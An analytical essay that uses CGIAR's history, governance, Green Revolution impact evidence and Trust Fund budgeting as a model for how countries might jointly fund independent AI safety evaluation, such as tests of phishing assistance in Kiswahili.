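# Pooled International Public Research as a Model for Shared AI Safety Evaluation

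## What CGIAR is and what AI safety evaluation requires

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or failing safeguards. A handful of companies, known as frontier laboratories, develop the most capable models, which people all over the world now use. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the means to test these models lie largely with the companies themselves or with institutions in a small number of well-resourced countries. A government elsewhere that wants to know whether a model will coach a fraudster in the local language has to rely on the developer's assurances or hope that someone abroad has checked.

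Such governments might be able to pay for the testing together, as governments already do for agricultural research. Since 1971, governments and foundations have jointly funded a group of international agricultural research centres, now known as CGIAR, whose results go to many countries that could not have afforded the research themselves. The comparison is limited because sharing a wheat variety is very different from sharing a test of a language model. But CGIAR has had 55 years to encounter problems with money, donors and control, while every government AI safety institute is less than a tenth as old.

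### How CGIAR began and who runs it

The research centres came before CGIAR itself. In 1943 the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, began a joint wheat programme. The *North America and Europe (NAE) Report*, part of an international assessment of agricultural science, treats this as the start of international agricultural research. In the 1960s Rockefeller and the Ford Foundation set up free-standing centres based on this idea: one for rice in the Philippines (1960), one for maize and wheat in Mexico (1966), and two for tropical agriculture, in Colombia and Nigeria (both 1967).

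The foundations could not pay for many more centres by themselves. Their directors met at Bellagio, in Italy, in 1969 to discuss further centres. Two more conferences there in the spring of 1970 ended in an agreement to set up a Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, as the STEPS Centre's *Bellagio Conference on international agricultural research* recounts. The group was established in 1971 under World Bank leadership, a participant recalled for the Rockefeller Foundation. The order of events matters for anyone who wants to copy the group, because the donors of 1971 had more than a plan to judge. Four centres were already working, and new wheat and rice were already growing in farmers' fields.

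The charter of CGIAR (2026) lists fifteen centres, each a separate legal entity with its own board and its own agreement with its host country. Each centre may raise its own money and may leave on a year's notice, so CGIAR is a fairly loose federation. The centres do research with universities, companies and the national programmes of the countries they serve. These programmes are the countries' own public research services, which test what the international centres produce and adapt it to local conditions.

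Governments, development banks and private foundations fund CGIAR. Its *Funders* page lists Burundi, Chad and Nepal as contributors alongside Germany, the United States and the Gates Foundation, and reports a staff of more than 9,000 people in 89 countries. According to *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Fowler and Coffey, 2026), the budget was about $1 billion in 2024, less than 1 per cent of world spending on agricultural research. Fowler and Coffey run organisations that promote such research and have defended the centres for decades, so their criticisms are worth hearing. One is that only about a third of the money goes to CGIAR as a whole or to its established programmes. Pooled funding, in the strict sense, is money from several donors held in one fund and allocated by a common process. Most of CGIAR's income does not meet that definition because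 donors earmark it for projects or places they choose. Even the common account, the CGIAR Trust Fund, has three "windows" that differ in how tightly donors may restrict their money.

Donors and users meet in the CGIAR Council, known until 15 June 2026 as the System Council, which keeps the strategy and its results under review. CGIAR's rules give up to fifteen regular voting seats to funders and five to developing countries, and four temporary seats bring the total to 24. India has its own seat, while Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Sudan and Uganda share one, which Nigeria currently fills with Kenya as its alternate. A country without a frontier laboratory that joined an AI version of CGIAR would probably share a seat in the same way.

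The CGIAR Board, which took its present form on the same day in June, answers to the Council for carrying the strategy out. CGIAR gives its members as twelve chairs of centre boards and six independents. Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia, became its first chair on 1 August, as CGIAR (2026) announced. The centres' chairs are there because the centres were unhappy. Before the change a CGIAR Council document conceded that they did not feel adequately represented, and that building trust among bodies with a history of competing was "a huge challenge". (Fifteen centres produce only twelve chairs because two of them share a board, and two others, which now work together as the Landscape Alliance, had not taken up their seat. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026) records the Council encouraging them to do so.)

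Fowler and Coffey think CGIAR's central organisation is far too large and would cut it down to a small coordinating team. They doubt that another reorganisation would make the centres cooperate while the incentives still reward competition for funds. That seems right, and it would also apply to AI institutes, which have their own budgets and reputations to protect.

### What it takes to test a model

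A Kenyan ministry might want to know whether a new model will help criminals write phishing messages in Kiswahili, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Adan and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which Kenyan researchers built fraud and phishing tasks for a joint test by national AI safety institutes in 2025.

The ministry first has to choose which harm to measure, because "phishing" is too vague. The worry could be a single message that a native speaker would believe, or an AI agent that picks the victims, writes to them and collects the passwords. The ministry also has to decide whether to compare the result with what a criminal could already do with a search engine. This step takes hardly any computing, but it requires people who know local fraud and have the standing to decide. Adan and colleagues use the term "design authority" for the power to decide what an evaluation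 tests, how it is scored and how to read the results.

Then somebody builds the tasks. The single-message version might need 200 requests, some blunt and some disguised, each with a rule for what counts as success. It should also include innocent requests, such as a bank's genuine warning to customers, because a model that refuses everything in Kiswahili is safe but useless. The agent version needs a mock email system with mock victims. Building the tasks takes skilled staff and data, in this case examples of real scams in the right language. The tasks and their scoring rules make up a test suite, which is the easiest part of the process to copy and give to another country.

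Next the ministry needs access to the model. With black-box access, testers send in text and read the model's replies, usually through the developer's paid online service. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it works, and they may be able to retrain it. If a model refuses all 200 requests, a black-box tester has difficulty telling whether it lacks the skill or has the skill behind a safeguard that a cleverer request would get past. A tester with the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then see what it can do. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on AI audits, consider black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits. They cite an existing standard for outside evaluators that sets open-ended querying as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal.

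In between, a developer may lend testers a version with its safeguards off, or grant pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before release. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives anyone with enough hardware white-box access without needing permission. Access to other models is the one input that a government cannot simply buy, because the developer can refuse.

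The fourth requirement is running the model. The same request can produce different answers, so testers run each task several times. They also try several phrasings, because a poorly written prompt makes a model look weaker than it is. Under black-box access, the model runs on the developer's computers and the tester pays by use, usually in dollars. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of poorly served languages pay more for the same useful output. White-box work on a large model requires specialised chips and engineers who can keep them running.

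The fifth step is scoring. A program can score some tasks, such as checking whether the agent obtained the mock password. Judging whether a message would fool someone in Mombasa takes a person, or a second AI model with a person checking a sample of its marks. A second model with weak Kiswahili will mark badly. Scores are also more precise when there are more tasks. If the model succeeds on 60 of 200 tasks, the score is 30 per cent, but with ordinary sampling error the true rate could plausibly be from 24 to 36 per cent. If it succeeds on 15 of 50, the score is the same but the range is about 17 to 43 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the next version is any worse.

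The last steps, interpreting and publishing the results, are mostly a matter of judgement. A score of thirty per cent may be alarming or trivial, depending on what criminals can do without the model. Publishing the tasks lets others check the work, but it also lets developers train on them, and a better score may then mean only that the model was trained on the test. Others have to take the testers' word if nothing is published. Much of the evaluation has to be repeated when the developer releases a new model.

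Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if the testers can use their own judgement and report without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. The testers must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves over the years. This depends partly on who holds what Adan and colleagues call infrastructure authority, meaning control of the computing, data, money and model access on which the test runs. If the developer or a friendly foreign institute holds it, the ministry can write an excellent test and still be unable to run it next year.

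### Why countries might share the bill, and why they might not

An international public good is something that many countries can use at once and that none can easily be excluded from. Fowler and Coffey describe the agricultural centres' innovations in these terms, as openly available to all. A published test suite looks similar, since Ghana can use it without leaving less for Peru.

Goods of this kind tend not to get built because a country that builds one alone bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. If a test suite costs 10 units to build and is worth 3 units to each of ten countries, a country that builds it alone loses 7, so none does. Yet the suite would be worth 30 to the ten together, and if they split the cost equally, each would pay 1 and receive 3.

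However, each country would gain even more by staying out while the others pay. If nine countries go ahead, they pay about 1.1 units each and still gain, while the tenth gets the full benefit of 3 units for nothing. Every country can see this, so each has a reason to wait. One remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each country promises its unit only if the other nine do the same. A country that refuses then loses the suite, so it no longer gains by staying out.

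In the same example, the project doesn't need all ten countries to pay. Four can split the cost at 2.5 each and gain 0.5 apiece, but three can't, since each would pay 3.3 for something worth 3. A group of exactly four is fairly stable because if one leaves, the project is no longer worthwhile for the other three, and the country that left gets nothing. Voluntary funding will therefore probably produce a few payers and many users. This is acceptable because the users still gain, but the payers will expect to decide what the suite tests.

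If a single rich country values the suite at 12, it will build one alone and the other nine can have it free. AI testing is arguably in this position now, with a few governments running their own institutes. The case for pooling then has to depend on what those institutes do not supply, such as tests in other languages, tests for other harms, or tests on terms that the borrowing country controls.

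Sharing is harder in practice than in the example. In the example, every country wants the same suite, but a set of Kiswahili fraud tasks may be worth 3 units to Kenya and nothing to Norway. One unit is also a trivial sum for some treasuries and a serious one for others. The example leaves out rivalry between countries. A country that is home to a frontier laboratory may not want that laboratory's failures published, and governments will hesitate to give adversaries a suite that measures skill at breaking into computer networks, because it can also teach that skill. The example also covers only the suite, and developers can still deny anyone access to the model even if the suite is free to all. Finally, the countries in the example pay once, whereas leaked tasks and new models would make the cost recurring.

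CGIAR's arrangement would carry over to AI only if three conditions held. First, one body would have to be able to make a shared product that many countries could use, despite their different languages and concerns and the need to keep some tasks secret. Second, funding would have to be steady enough to keep specialist staff and repeat the tests on each new generation of models, even when a large donor loses interest. Third, users would have to be able to adapt what they receive. National programmes do this in agriculture, and in AI it would fall to people in each country who can rewrite the tasks, judge the answers and get a model to run them on.

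## How improved wheat and rice reached farmers through CGIAR

Short-stemmed wheat and rice are the best example of a product that a few international centres developed and dozens of countries then adapted. The jump in harvests that followed from the mid-1960s, mainly in Asia and Latin America, became known as the Green Revolution. Much of CGIAR's reputation rests on it, so it matters how much the centres contributed to the gain and why most African farmers missed it for decades.

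### From the first crosses to farmers' fields

Traditional wheat and rice plants have long, thin stalks. With plenty of fertiliser, their heads of grain grow so heavy that many of the plants topple before harvest, a problem breeders call lodging. Shorter, stiffer stalks stay upright, so farmers can use more fertiliser and harvest more grain. Short plants also put less of their growth into straw and more into grain. If a hectare produces 10 tonnes of plant matter above ground, increasing the share that is grain from 30 to 45 per cent raises the harvest from 3 tonnes to 4.5.

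Breeders call these shorter plants semi-dwarf. *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops* traces their height to genes connected with gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. Semi-dwarf rice has a faulty gene and makes less of the hormone, while semi-dwarf wheat makes it but responds to it less. Because one gene has a large effect on height, breeders can easily pass the trait on. They can cross a short plant with a tall local variety, sow the offspring over several generations and pick out the short ones by eye.

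The gene for short stems in wheat came from Norin 10, a Japanese variety descended from a short Japanese wheat and a high-yielding American one, according to *Q&A*, a primer on crop breeding. The American breeder Orville Vogel was working with it by 1949. It reached the Rockefeller programme in Mexico in 1953, according to Evenson and Gollin's *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (2001). Norman Borlaug, who led that programme, combined short stems with resistance to rust, a fungal disease. *Will Plant Genome Editing Play a Decisive Role in “Quantum-Leap” Improvements* reports that his semi-dwarf varieties made up 95 per cent of Mexico's wheat by 1963. The programme later became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT). In 1962, breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines made the cross that produced IR8, the first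 semi-dwarf rice to spread across many countries.

Most crosses don't produce a useful variety, so breeders benefit from making many. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimate that IRRI's breeders averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in the early days, when India's entire national rice programme was making a few dozen. IRRI's breeders could also use parent plants from many countries, which few national programmes could do.

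After several generations of selection, a centre has plants that breed true but doesn't yet know where they will grow well. It therefore sends trial nurseries, which are sets of seed from its most promising lines, to researchers in many countries. The researchers grow the lines beside their own varieties, report the results and keep any lines they want. A national programme can release a line unchanged, perhaps under a local name, or use it as a parent in its own crosses. In the period before treaties governed the exchange of seed, the centres put their lines in the public domain, and any country could take them.

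Semi-dwarf wheat spread quickly after it left Mexico. Borlaug took seed to India in 1963. India released two varieties from the Mexican programme in 1965, and Pakistan released its first at about the same time. Gollin and colleagues report that by 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. By 1977–78 the area had doubled and covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land. Many farmers got the seed from other farmers, since part of one year's harvest can be sown the next.

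Rice needed more local breeding. An Indian study summarised by Evenson and Gollin concluded that the first semi-dwarf rices would have suited only about 35 per cent of India's irrigated and rainfed rice land. Later generations, with resistance to pests, diseases and other local stresses, raised the share to more than 80 per cent. National breeders did much of this breeding, though they still used a lot of material from the centres.

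The centres mostly did the collecting and mass crossing, while national programmes did the local trials, the official releases and much of the later breeding. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 releases of modern varieties in 11 food crops between 1965 and 1998. A centre had made the cross for 36 per cent of them. Another 22 per cent came from national crosses with at least one ancestor from a centre, and the remaining 42 per cent had no such ancestor. The 36 per cent figure overstates the centres' share a little because several countries often released the same variety. If each variety is counted once, the centres' crosses account for 20 to 25 per cent.

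Even that is a lot for centres that employed about 3 per cent of the developing world's maize researchers and 4 per cent of its wheat researchers. The far richer research systems of the United States, Japan and Europe had trained many of the scientists but contributed very little directly. Evenson and Gollin's explanation is that the centres worked where the crops grew and had instructions to serve those places. This is a reason to doubt that the AI institutes of rich countries will produce the tests other countries need as a by-product of their own work.

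### How much of the gain came from CGIAR

Farmers who sowed the new seed usually bought more fertiliser too, and many had irrigation. National breeders also helped develop most of the varieties. Economists have used several methods to separate these contributions. They agree that the gains were large but are much less sure how much each factor contributed.

Evenson and Gollin wrote their 2001 paper for CGIAR's Standing Panel on Impact Assessment (SPIA), an outside panel that studies the research's results, and published a shorter account in *Science* in 2003. For each crop and region, they multiplied the share of land under modern varieties by the productivity gain from switching to them. If half the land has switched and switching raises productivity by 40 per cent, breeding has raised overall productivity by 20 per cent. Productivity means output for a given amount of inputs, so in principle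 the estimate excludes gains from extra fertiliser and water. By this method, breeding accounts for more than half of the productivity growth in developing countries' agriculture.

They then used a model of world food markets to estimate what 1999 would have looked like without these gains. If developing countries had made no gains from breeding since 1965, food prices would have been 35 to 66 per cent higher. Another 32 to 42 million young children would have been malnourished, an increase of 6 to 8 percentage points in the share of young children affected. Farmers in rich countries would have offset some of the losses by growing and exporting more.

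To isolate the centres' contribution, Evenson and Gollin ran the model again without international research but kept the national programmes. They concluded that 50 to 60 per cent of the Green Revolution might have happened anyway. This is probably the most useful estimate for judging CGIAR, but it is also one of the least certain, because it assumes that national programmes would have made up for the missing centres by producing 25 to 50 per cent more varieties than they did. Yet Evenson and Gollin also found that material from the centres had raised national investment in breeding by about 15 per cent, because it gave national breeders something worth working on. Without the centres, those programmes might have done less, in which case the model understates what the centres added.

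Gollin and colleagues used a different design, based on improved varieties of different crops arriving at different times. They compared the yields of 16 crops before and after an international centre released the first high-yielding variety. Their controls included nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, that had received no serious breeding effort. They compared crops within the same country and year, so that good weather or a general rise in fertiliser use would affect both groups equally. Yields of the two groups had followed the same trend before the releases. Yields of the improved crop were 9 per cent higher relative to the others ten years after a release, and 75 per cent higher after forty years.

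This only partly removes the influence of fertiliser and irrigation. The new varieties respond better to fertiliser, so farmers have reason to use more on them than on taro, and the estimate includes the extra grain. The estimate is a fair measure of what the seed made possible, but it overstates what the seed would have done alone.

Gollin and colleagues estimated each country's gain by weighting the estimated gain for each crop by its share of the country's food production in the early 1960s. For example, if breeding raised wheat yields by 80 per cent and sorghum yields by 10 per cent, a country that had grown four parts wheat to one part sorghum would gain 66 per cent overall, while one with the opposite mix would gain 24 per cent. Neither country could have chosen its crops in 1961 with the breeders' later success in mind, so a difference in their later growth is good evidence of the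 effect of the improved seed.

Across 90 developing countries, the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per person 17 per cent lower in 2010 and cost $83 trillion in total. Gollin and colleagues also estimate that income might be half its present level if the Green Revolution had never happened, but they stress that this figure is very uncertain. None of these figures separates CGIAR from national programmes. The clock starts when a centre releases its first variety, and everything that national breeders did over the following decades counts as part of the effect. (Gollin also sat on SPIA while he was writing early drafts.)

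Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, assessed whether the money was well spent using the benefit-cost ratio, which divides the value of the benefits by the costs after adjusting both for when they occurred. They collected earlier studies, put the results on a common basis and found a median ratio of about 10 to 1. The collection includes 170 estimates for CGIAR and 522 for developing countries' national systems, according to *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D*, and the median is about the same for both. Much of the research was joint, so the similar medians do not support closing the centres and giving the money to national programmes.

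Economists may prefer to study successful projects, which would push a median like this up. A second calculation by Alston and colleagues handles this problem rather well. They compared the benefits of just nine projects, all on successful crop varieties, with CGIAR's entire cost from 1960 to 2010, including its failures. The benefits were $1,783 billion and the cost was $59.7 billion. They credited CGIAR with a quarter of the benefits and national partners and others with the rest, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 7.5 to 1.

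Crediting CGIAR with a quarter of the benefits is a convention, not a measurement, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. With a tenth of the benefits the ratio would still be about 3 to 1, and CGIAR would break even with 3.4 per cent. A bigger worry is whether the nine projects were worth $1,783 billion, because the foundation that commissioned the work describes itself, in *The Magic of CGIAR Research*, as an advocacy organisation. Still, if CGIAR is credited with a quarter, the benefits would have to be overstated about sevenfold for it to have made a loss, which seems unlikely. Despite this record, donors have reduced the share of their money that goes to farm productivity.

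Good evidence on newer work is scarcer. SPIA's *Estimating the Returns on Investment for Select CGIAR Innovations* (2026) covers only four innovations, including flood-tolerant rice in Bangladesh and drought-tolerant maize in Ethiopia. Others seemed suitable but lacked the necessary data. SPIA (2026) called for programmes to record their costs from the start and to plan impact studies before an innovation spreads. An AI network could do both cheaply if it started on its first day.

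### Why the gains came late to sub-Saharan Africa

Evenson and Gollin estimate that in the 1970s and 1980s plant breeding added roughly 1 per cent a year to agricultural growth in Asia and about a quarter of that in sub-Saharan Africa. Even in the 1990s, African farmers gained only about half as much from plant breeding as farmers in other regions.

One reason is that rich countries had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades, so CGIAR's breeders inherited good parent plants and knew where to look for useful genes. Nobody had done the same for cassava, millet or sorghum, on which many Africans depend. High-yielding millet and sorghum appeared only in the 1980s, and most root crops took longer still.

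Growing conditions also vary widely across Africa, and a crop variety bred for one place often does poorly in another. This was true even in the United States, where hybrid maize took about twenty years to reach farmers in Iowa and another twenty to reach Alabama. Alabama's farmers had to wait for somebody to breed hybrids for Alabama because the Iowa hybrids were of no use to them.

In the 1960s and 1970s, national and international programmes tried to skip local breeding in Africa by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America. They released a fair number, but hardly any farmers planted them, except for the wheat. According to IAASTD, the international assessment of agricultural science, some tasted wrong or grew less well than the traditional varieties. Better varieties arrived in the 1980s, after breeders had started working with plants already suited to African conditions.

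How much weak national programmes are to blame is less clear. Evenson and Gollin point out that African governments spent as much on agricultural research and advice, relative to the value of their farm output, as Asian ones did. They think the late start and the mix of crops explain most of the gap. But where farm output is low, a high ratio can mean a small programme, and the centres' share of new varieties is highest in Africa and the Middle East because national breeding there is weak. Alston and colleagues report that, in a comparison focused on Africa, a third of national research systems spent less in 2015 than in 2000.

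Farmers also can't benefit from a good variety if nobody sells the seed. Ariga, Mabaya and colleagues (2019), in *Can improved agricultural technologies spur a green revolution in Africa?*, found that seed and fertiliser markets remained underdeveloped in most of the region's countries. In Uganda, where most rural households grow maize, only 9 per cent get seed from the formal system, according to Lybbert, Stevenson and Visaria (2025), in *From the Field*. More than half of the hybrid seed there is saved from an earlier harvest, and it loses much of its benefit because hybrids don't breed true. More than a third of the government's district posts for agricultural officers were vacant in 2021.

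### What DNA tests and national surveys found

To learn which varieties farmers were growing, researchers used to ask the farmers or experts. SPIA now lists the innovations CGIAR has produced for a country, picks those likely to have spread, and adds questions about them to a national household survey. For some crops, the survey teams also take plant samples, and a laboratory compares the samples' DNA with that of known varieties.

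Farmers are often wrong about which crop varieties they grow. *SPIA Ethiopia Report 2024* (Alemu, Ambel and colleagues, 2024) reports that farmers' own accounts would have understated the use of improved maize in Ethiopia by 15 percentage points and misidentified which farmers used it. In Bangladesh, by contrast, 59 per cent of rice-growing households said they grew CGIAR-related varieties in the irrigated season, but DNA tests put the figure at 52 per cent.

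Lybbert and colleagues brought together the results from four countries. Some of them appear below, as shares of the households that grow the crop.

| Innovation | Country | Share of growers |
|---|---|---|
| Drought-tolerant maize | Uganda | 58% (41% an older variety) |
| CGIAR-related cassava | Viet Nam | 54% |
| Drought-tolerant maize | Ethiopia | 24% in 2018/19, 40% in 2021/22 |
| Alternate wetting and drying of rice | Bangladesh | 15–19% |
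| Flood-tolerant rice | Bangladesh | 7.3% (self-reported) |
| Orange-fleshed sweetpotato | Uganda | under 5% |
| Alternate wetting and drying of rice | Viet Nam | 3–5% |

The Ethiopian figures are impressive because improved maize spread during three years of drought, civil war and pandemic. The state promoted the seed heavily, and it increasingly reached poor and remote households. Alemu and colleagues estimate that between 5.8 and 11.5 million Ethiopian households use at least one innovation linked to CGIAR research. The range is wide because the upper figure includes innovations with only weak links to CGIAR. A few innovations reach millions of households, but most reach very few. Alemu and colleagues consider this normal for a working research system, and the payoff studies support them, since the returns from a handful of varieties covered the cost of the rest of the research.

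Farming practices have often spread less well than seed. One example is alternate wetting and drying, in which farmers let a rice field partly dry out before flooding it again. In trials, this saves water and cuts methane without reducing the harvest. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, training farmers in the method reduced their water use only if they paid for water by the hour. Farmers who paid by area saved no money by using less. None of the surveyed farmers reported using the simple plastic pipe that IRRI recommends for checking the water level. Practices can still spread where someone keeps paying for them, as large programmes did for soil and water conservation in Ethiopia.

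Orange-fleshed sweetpotato, which farmers plant from vines instead of seed, failed for a similar reason. It contains more vitamin A than pale varieties, and children's growth improved where charities handed out the vines. When the projects ended, farmers stopped growing it. HarvestPlus, the programme behind the crop, had projected that farmers would keep adopting it, based on assumptions that Lybbert and colleagues call unrealistic.

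That is a good reason for someone other than the promoter to do the counting. Governments also have an interest in the numbers. Ethiopia's statistical service put the 2022/23 wheat harvest at 15.1 million tonnes, while American and United Nations estimates were 5.8 million. SPIA's Ethiopian surveys depend on a partnership with the same statistical service, but they use DNA samples, which are harder to exaggerate than harvest totals.

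### Who lost, and what it did to the land

A long-standing complaint about the Green Revolution is that it helped farmers who were already doing well. The new seed did best with irrigation and fertiliser, which poorer farmers often lacked, and bigger harvests lowered prices even for farmers who couldn't use it. Suppose a farmer sells a tonne of grain for $200 and spends $150 growing it. If the new seed cuts her cost to $110 and the price falls to $170, her profit rises from $50 to $60. A neighbour who cannot use the seed still spends $150, so his profit falls from $50 to $20.

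Defenders largely accept this. Evenson and Gollin, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, wrote that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices. Defenders mainly reply that consumers gained from cheaper food, on which poor households spend much of their income. Critics go further, and *Who is resilient in Africa’s Green Revolution?* cites several authors who found only modest gains in productivity and deeper poverty among the poorest producers. The modest gains are hard to reconcile with the results from 90 countries, but the poorest could well have become poorer in many places, because a national average can rise while they lose.

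Critics object that the new varieties brought more fertiliser, heavier irrigation and the loss of traditional varieties. Lybbert and colleagues list excessive fertiliser use as a present problem in Viet Nam. The usual answer is that higher yields spare land, since farmers would otherwise have ploughed up more forest and grassland to grow the same food. Higher yields can also have the opposite effect, because they make farming more profitable and can draw more land into it, especially in countries that export. But Gollin and colleagues found that the Green Revolution tended to reduce the area under farming, and *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions* found that improved varieties slowed the global expansion of cropland between 1961 and 2015.

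The same study estimates that improved varieties lowered world crop prices by less than 2 per cent, far less than the 35 to 66 per cent in Evenson and Gollin's model. The estimates may differ because the two studies treat trade and demand differently. The defence against the first complaint depends on the benefit to consumers, which is much less certain than the rise in yields.

Evenson and Gollin also asked, in a passage that Mantell (2003) quotes, what alternative could have fed a fast-growing population with less environmental damage. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the research should never have happened, but not to a critic who would have spent the same money on sorghum, millet and dry land. The main impact studies compare the Green Revolution with less or later research, never with different research.

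### What made the seed spread

Semi-dwarf wheat was free, and a farmer with one sack of seed could have many the next year without CIMMYT's permission or help. An AI test suite is even cheaper to copy, but using it requires access to a company's model, whereas the wheat needed only land, water and fertiliser, which farmers could often get for themselves.

The seed also had to suit local growing conditions. Translating an English-language fraud test into Kiswahili would be quick but might repeat the mistake of sending Asian varieties to Africa in the 1960s, because the scams, payment systems and ways of winning a victim's trust may all be different. Building tests from local cases takes longer, as breeding from African plants did, but is more likely to produce tests that people use.

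Adaptation on that scale needed many capable people outside the centres. The centres employed 3 or 4 per cent of maize and wheat researchers, and they could be so productive because national programmes employed most of the rest. An AI evaluation network that hired a strong central team but left each member with one official would copy the smaller part of this system.

Finally, farmers could see the benefit in their own fields within a season, and they kept it. AI evaluation seems to differ most from wheat in this respect. If a ministry tests a model and the developer then fixes a fault, the benefit is a prevented fraud, perhaps in another country, and the ministry has little to show its treasury. A safety test is in this way more like alternate wetting and drying, which Bangladeshi farmers took up when it lowered their own water bills.

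## CGIAR's Trust Fund and its unstable income

The governments that fund CGIAR are mostly far from the farmers who benefit, and they have to justify the expense every year. In December 2024 CGIAR approved a budget of $344 million for its joint work in 2025, but a year later it approved only $221 million for 2026. Donors have since made up much of the difference, mostly for purposes they chose. An AI evaluation network would need steadier income.

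### How money reaches a centre

The World Bank is the trustee of the CGIAR Trust Fund, and donors sign an agreement with the Bank that names one of three funding windows. A government with $10 million to spend on better maize could pay it into Window 1, which is untied. CGIAR would then divide the money among its 13 research programmes, and some of it might go to fish farming. Through Window 2, the government could choose the breeding programme, whose managers would decide how much to spend on maize. Through Window 3, it could give the money to a single centre, probably CIMMYT, for a maize project of its own design. It could also bypass the Trust Fund and give CIMMYT a bilateral grant.

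Donors can restrict Window 2 money further, to one area of work within a programme. Under a rule that CGIAR (2024) introduced with its 2025 budget, they may do this with at most half of what they give through Windows 1 and 2, though work on genebanks is exempt from the limit. CGIAR calls both windows pooled funding, although only Window 1 leaves the choice of programme to a common process.

A 2 per cent charge for central costs applies to money given by any route, which comes to $200,000 on a gift of $10 million. In its budget for 2026 and 2027, CGIAR (2025) expected the charge to raise about $14 million in 2026. Central functions, including governance and independent evaluation, would cost about $40 million, with nearly $20 million of that coming from Window 1. Donors of untied money therefore pay much of the overhead on everyone else's projects. This gives them a reason to stop giving untied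 money, so the free-rider problem also arises among the donors who do pay.

Every December, CGIAR writes to each centre with an estimate of the funding that centre will get from each programme in the coming year. For 2026, the letters went out on 18 December, two weeks before the year began.

### How CGIAR counts promises

CGIAR bases its budget for the next year on what donors have told it by 1 November, when it has received very little of that year's money. It sorts expected contributions into written commitments, pledges (stated intentions) and prospective money still under discussion. It then counts most of them at less than face value, based on how much has arrived in the past.

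| Status of the money | Counted at | For 2025 ($m) | For 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in advance | 100% | 1.0 | 30.6 |
| Committed, in dollars | 100% | 31.5 | 48.5 |
| Committed, in other currencies | 96% | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Pledged, in dollars | 95% | 86.0 | 5.7 |
| Pledged, in other currencies | 91% | 130.2 | 110.7 |
| Prospective | 80% for 2025, 85% for 2026 | 54.1 | 12.9 |
| Total at face value | | 328.5 | 214.1 |
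| Total after discounts | | 300.6 | 201.7 |

The 91 per cent figure allows for two risks. CGIAR takes 5 per cent off a pledge because the donor may not deliver, and a further 4 per cent if the pledge is not in dollars, because the dollar may rise before the donor pays. A pledge in euros worth $10 million today therefore counts as $9.1 million.

The baseline scenario is the discounted total plus some smaller income, and programmes are meant to be able to plan on it with confidence. The surge scenario is what CGIAR would have if every promise were kept. For 2026, the baseline was $221.1 million and the surge figure was $233.5 million. For 2025, they were much further apart, at $344 million and $442 million, and the surge figure didn't match its definition, since all the listed promises at full value plus other income came to only $371 million. The other $70 million or so seems to have been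 money that CGIAR hoped to raise from new donors.

CGIAR adopted this method in 2024, after the Council asked it to revise that year's provisional budget. CGIAR (2024) presented the cautious baseline as protection against swings in income during the year. This baseline is better than counting every pledge in full, but it gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose ten donors each pledge $10 million and each has a 5 per cent chance of paying nothing. The discounted total is $95 million. The chance that all ten pay is about 60 per cent, so in about four years out of ten income will be $90 million or less. If one donor had pledged $40 million of the total, losing that donor would reduce income by eight times the $5 million discount. The example also treats the donors as independent, whereas real donors often cut their aid at the same time.

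### Earlier shortages and reforms

CGIAR had run short of money before, in the early 1990s and again in the mid-2010s. In 2020, during the pandemic, some funders paid that year's contributions early, and a few paid for 2021 as well, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC10* (2020). Early payment helps a centre pay its staff on time, but it doesn't increase total funding.

The latest reform was meant to make income larger and more predictable. A group of donors, centre managers and outside experts developed a new funding model, and CGIAR's *Financial Model Reference Group Proposed funding model* (2024) presented it to the Council that June. As a result, CGIAR brought back separate Window 2 accounts for named programmes from 2025 and kept Window 1 for untied money. The new rules made it clearer what donors were funding but did not require them to contribute.

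Pooled funding looked fairly stable at this point. CGIAR budgeted $249 million of new pooled money for its programmes in 2023, $275 million in 2024 and $261 million in 2025. It also aimed to double its total income, including Window 3 and bilateral grants, to $2 billion a year by 2030.

### The fall and the partial recovery

The drop from $344 million to $221 million slightly overstates the decline in funding, because the 2025 budget included $33 million left over from 2024 and the 2026 budget had no carry-over. But the 2026 budget counted about $9 million of investment income and project grants of a kind that the 2025 budget left out. New contributions to Windows 1 and 2, a fairer comparison, fell by a third, from $301 million to $202 million.

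Both figures are plans, and CGIAR never had $344 million to spend in 2025. Late that year, it estimated that it would spend $264 million. The 2026 budget was about 16 per cent below that estimate.

The research programmes began 2025 expecting $288.7 million. By June they expected $219.6 million, and in December they learned that they should plan on $176.9 million for 2026. *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio* (Milach and Sundstrom, 2026) reported that by 14 April the expected total for 2026 had risen to $229.1 million, 4 per cent more than in 2025. This was still well below the average for 2022–24. The programmes fared very differently.

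| Programme ($m) | 2025, first budget | 2025, revised in June | 2026, first budget | 2026, revised in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | 51.8 | 36.0 | 21.6 | 35.3 |
| Sustainable farming | 36.0 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Livestock and fish | 28.4 | 19.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Climate action | 18.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
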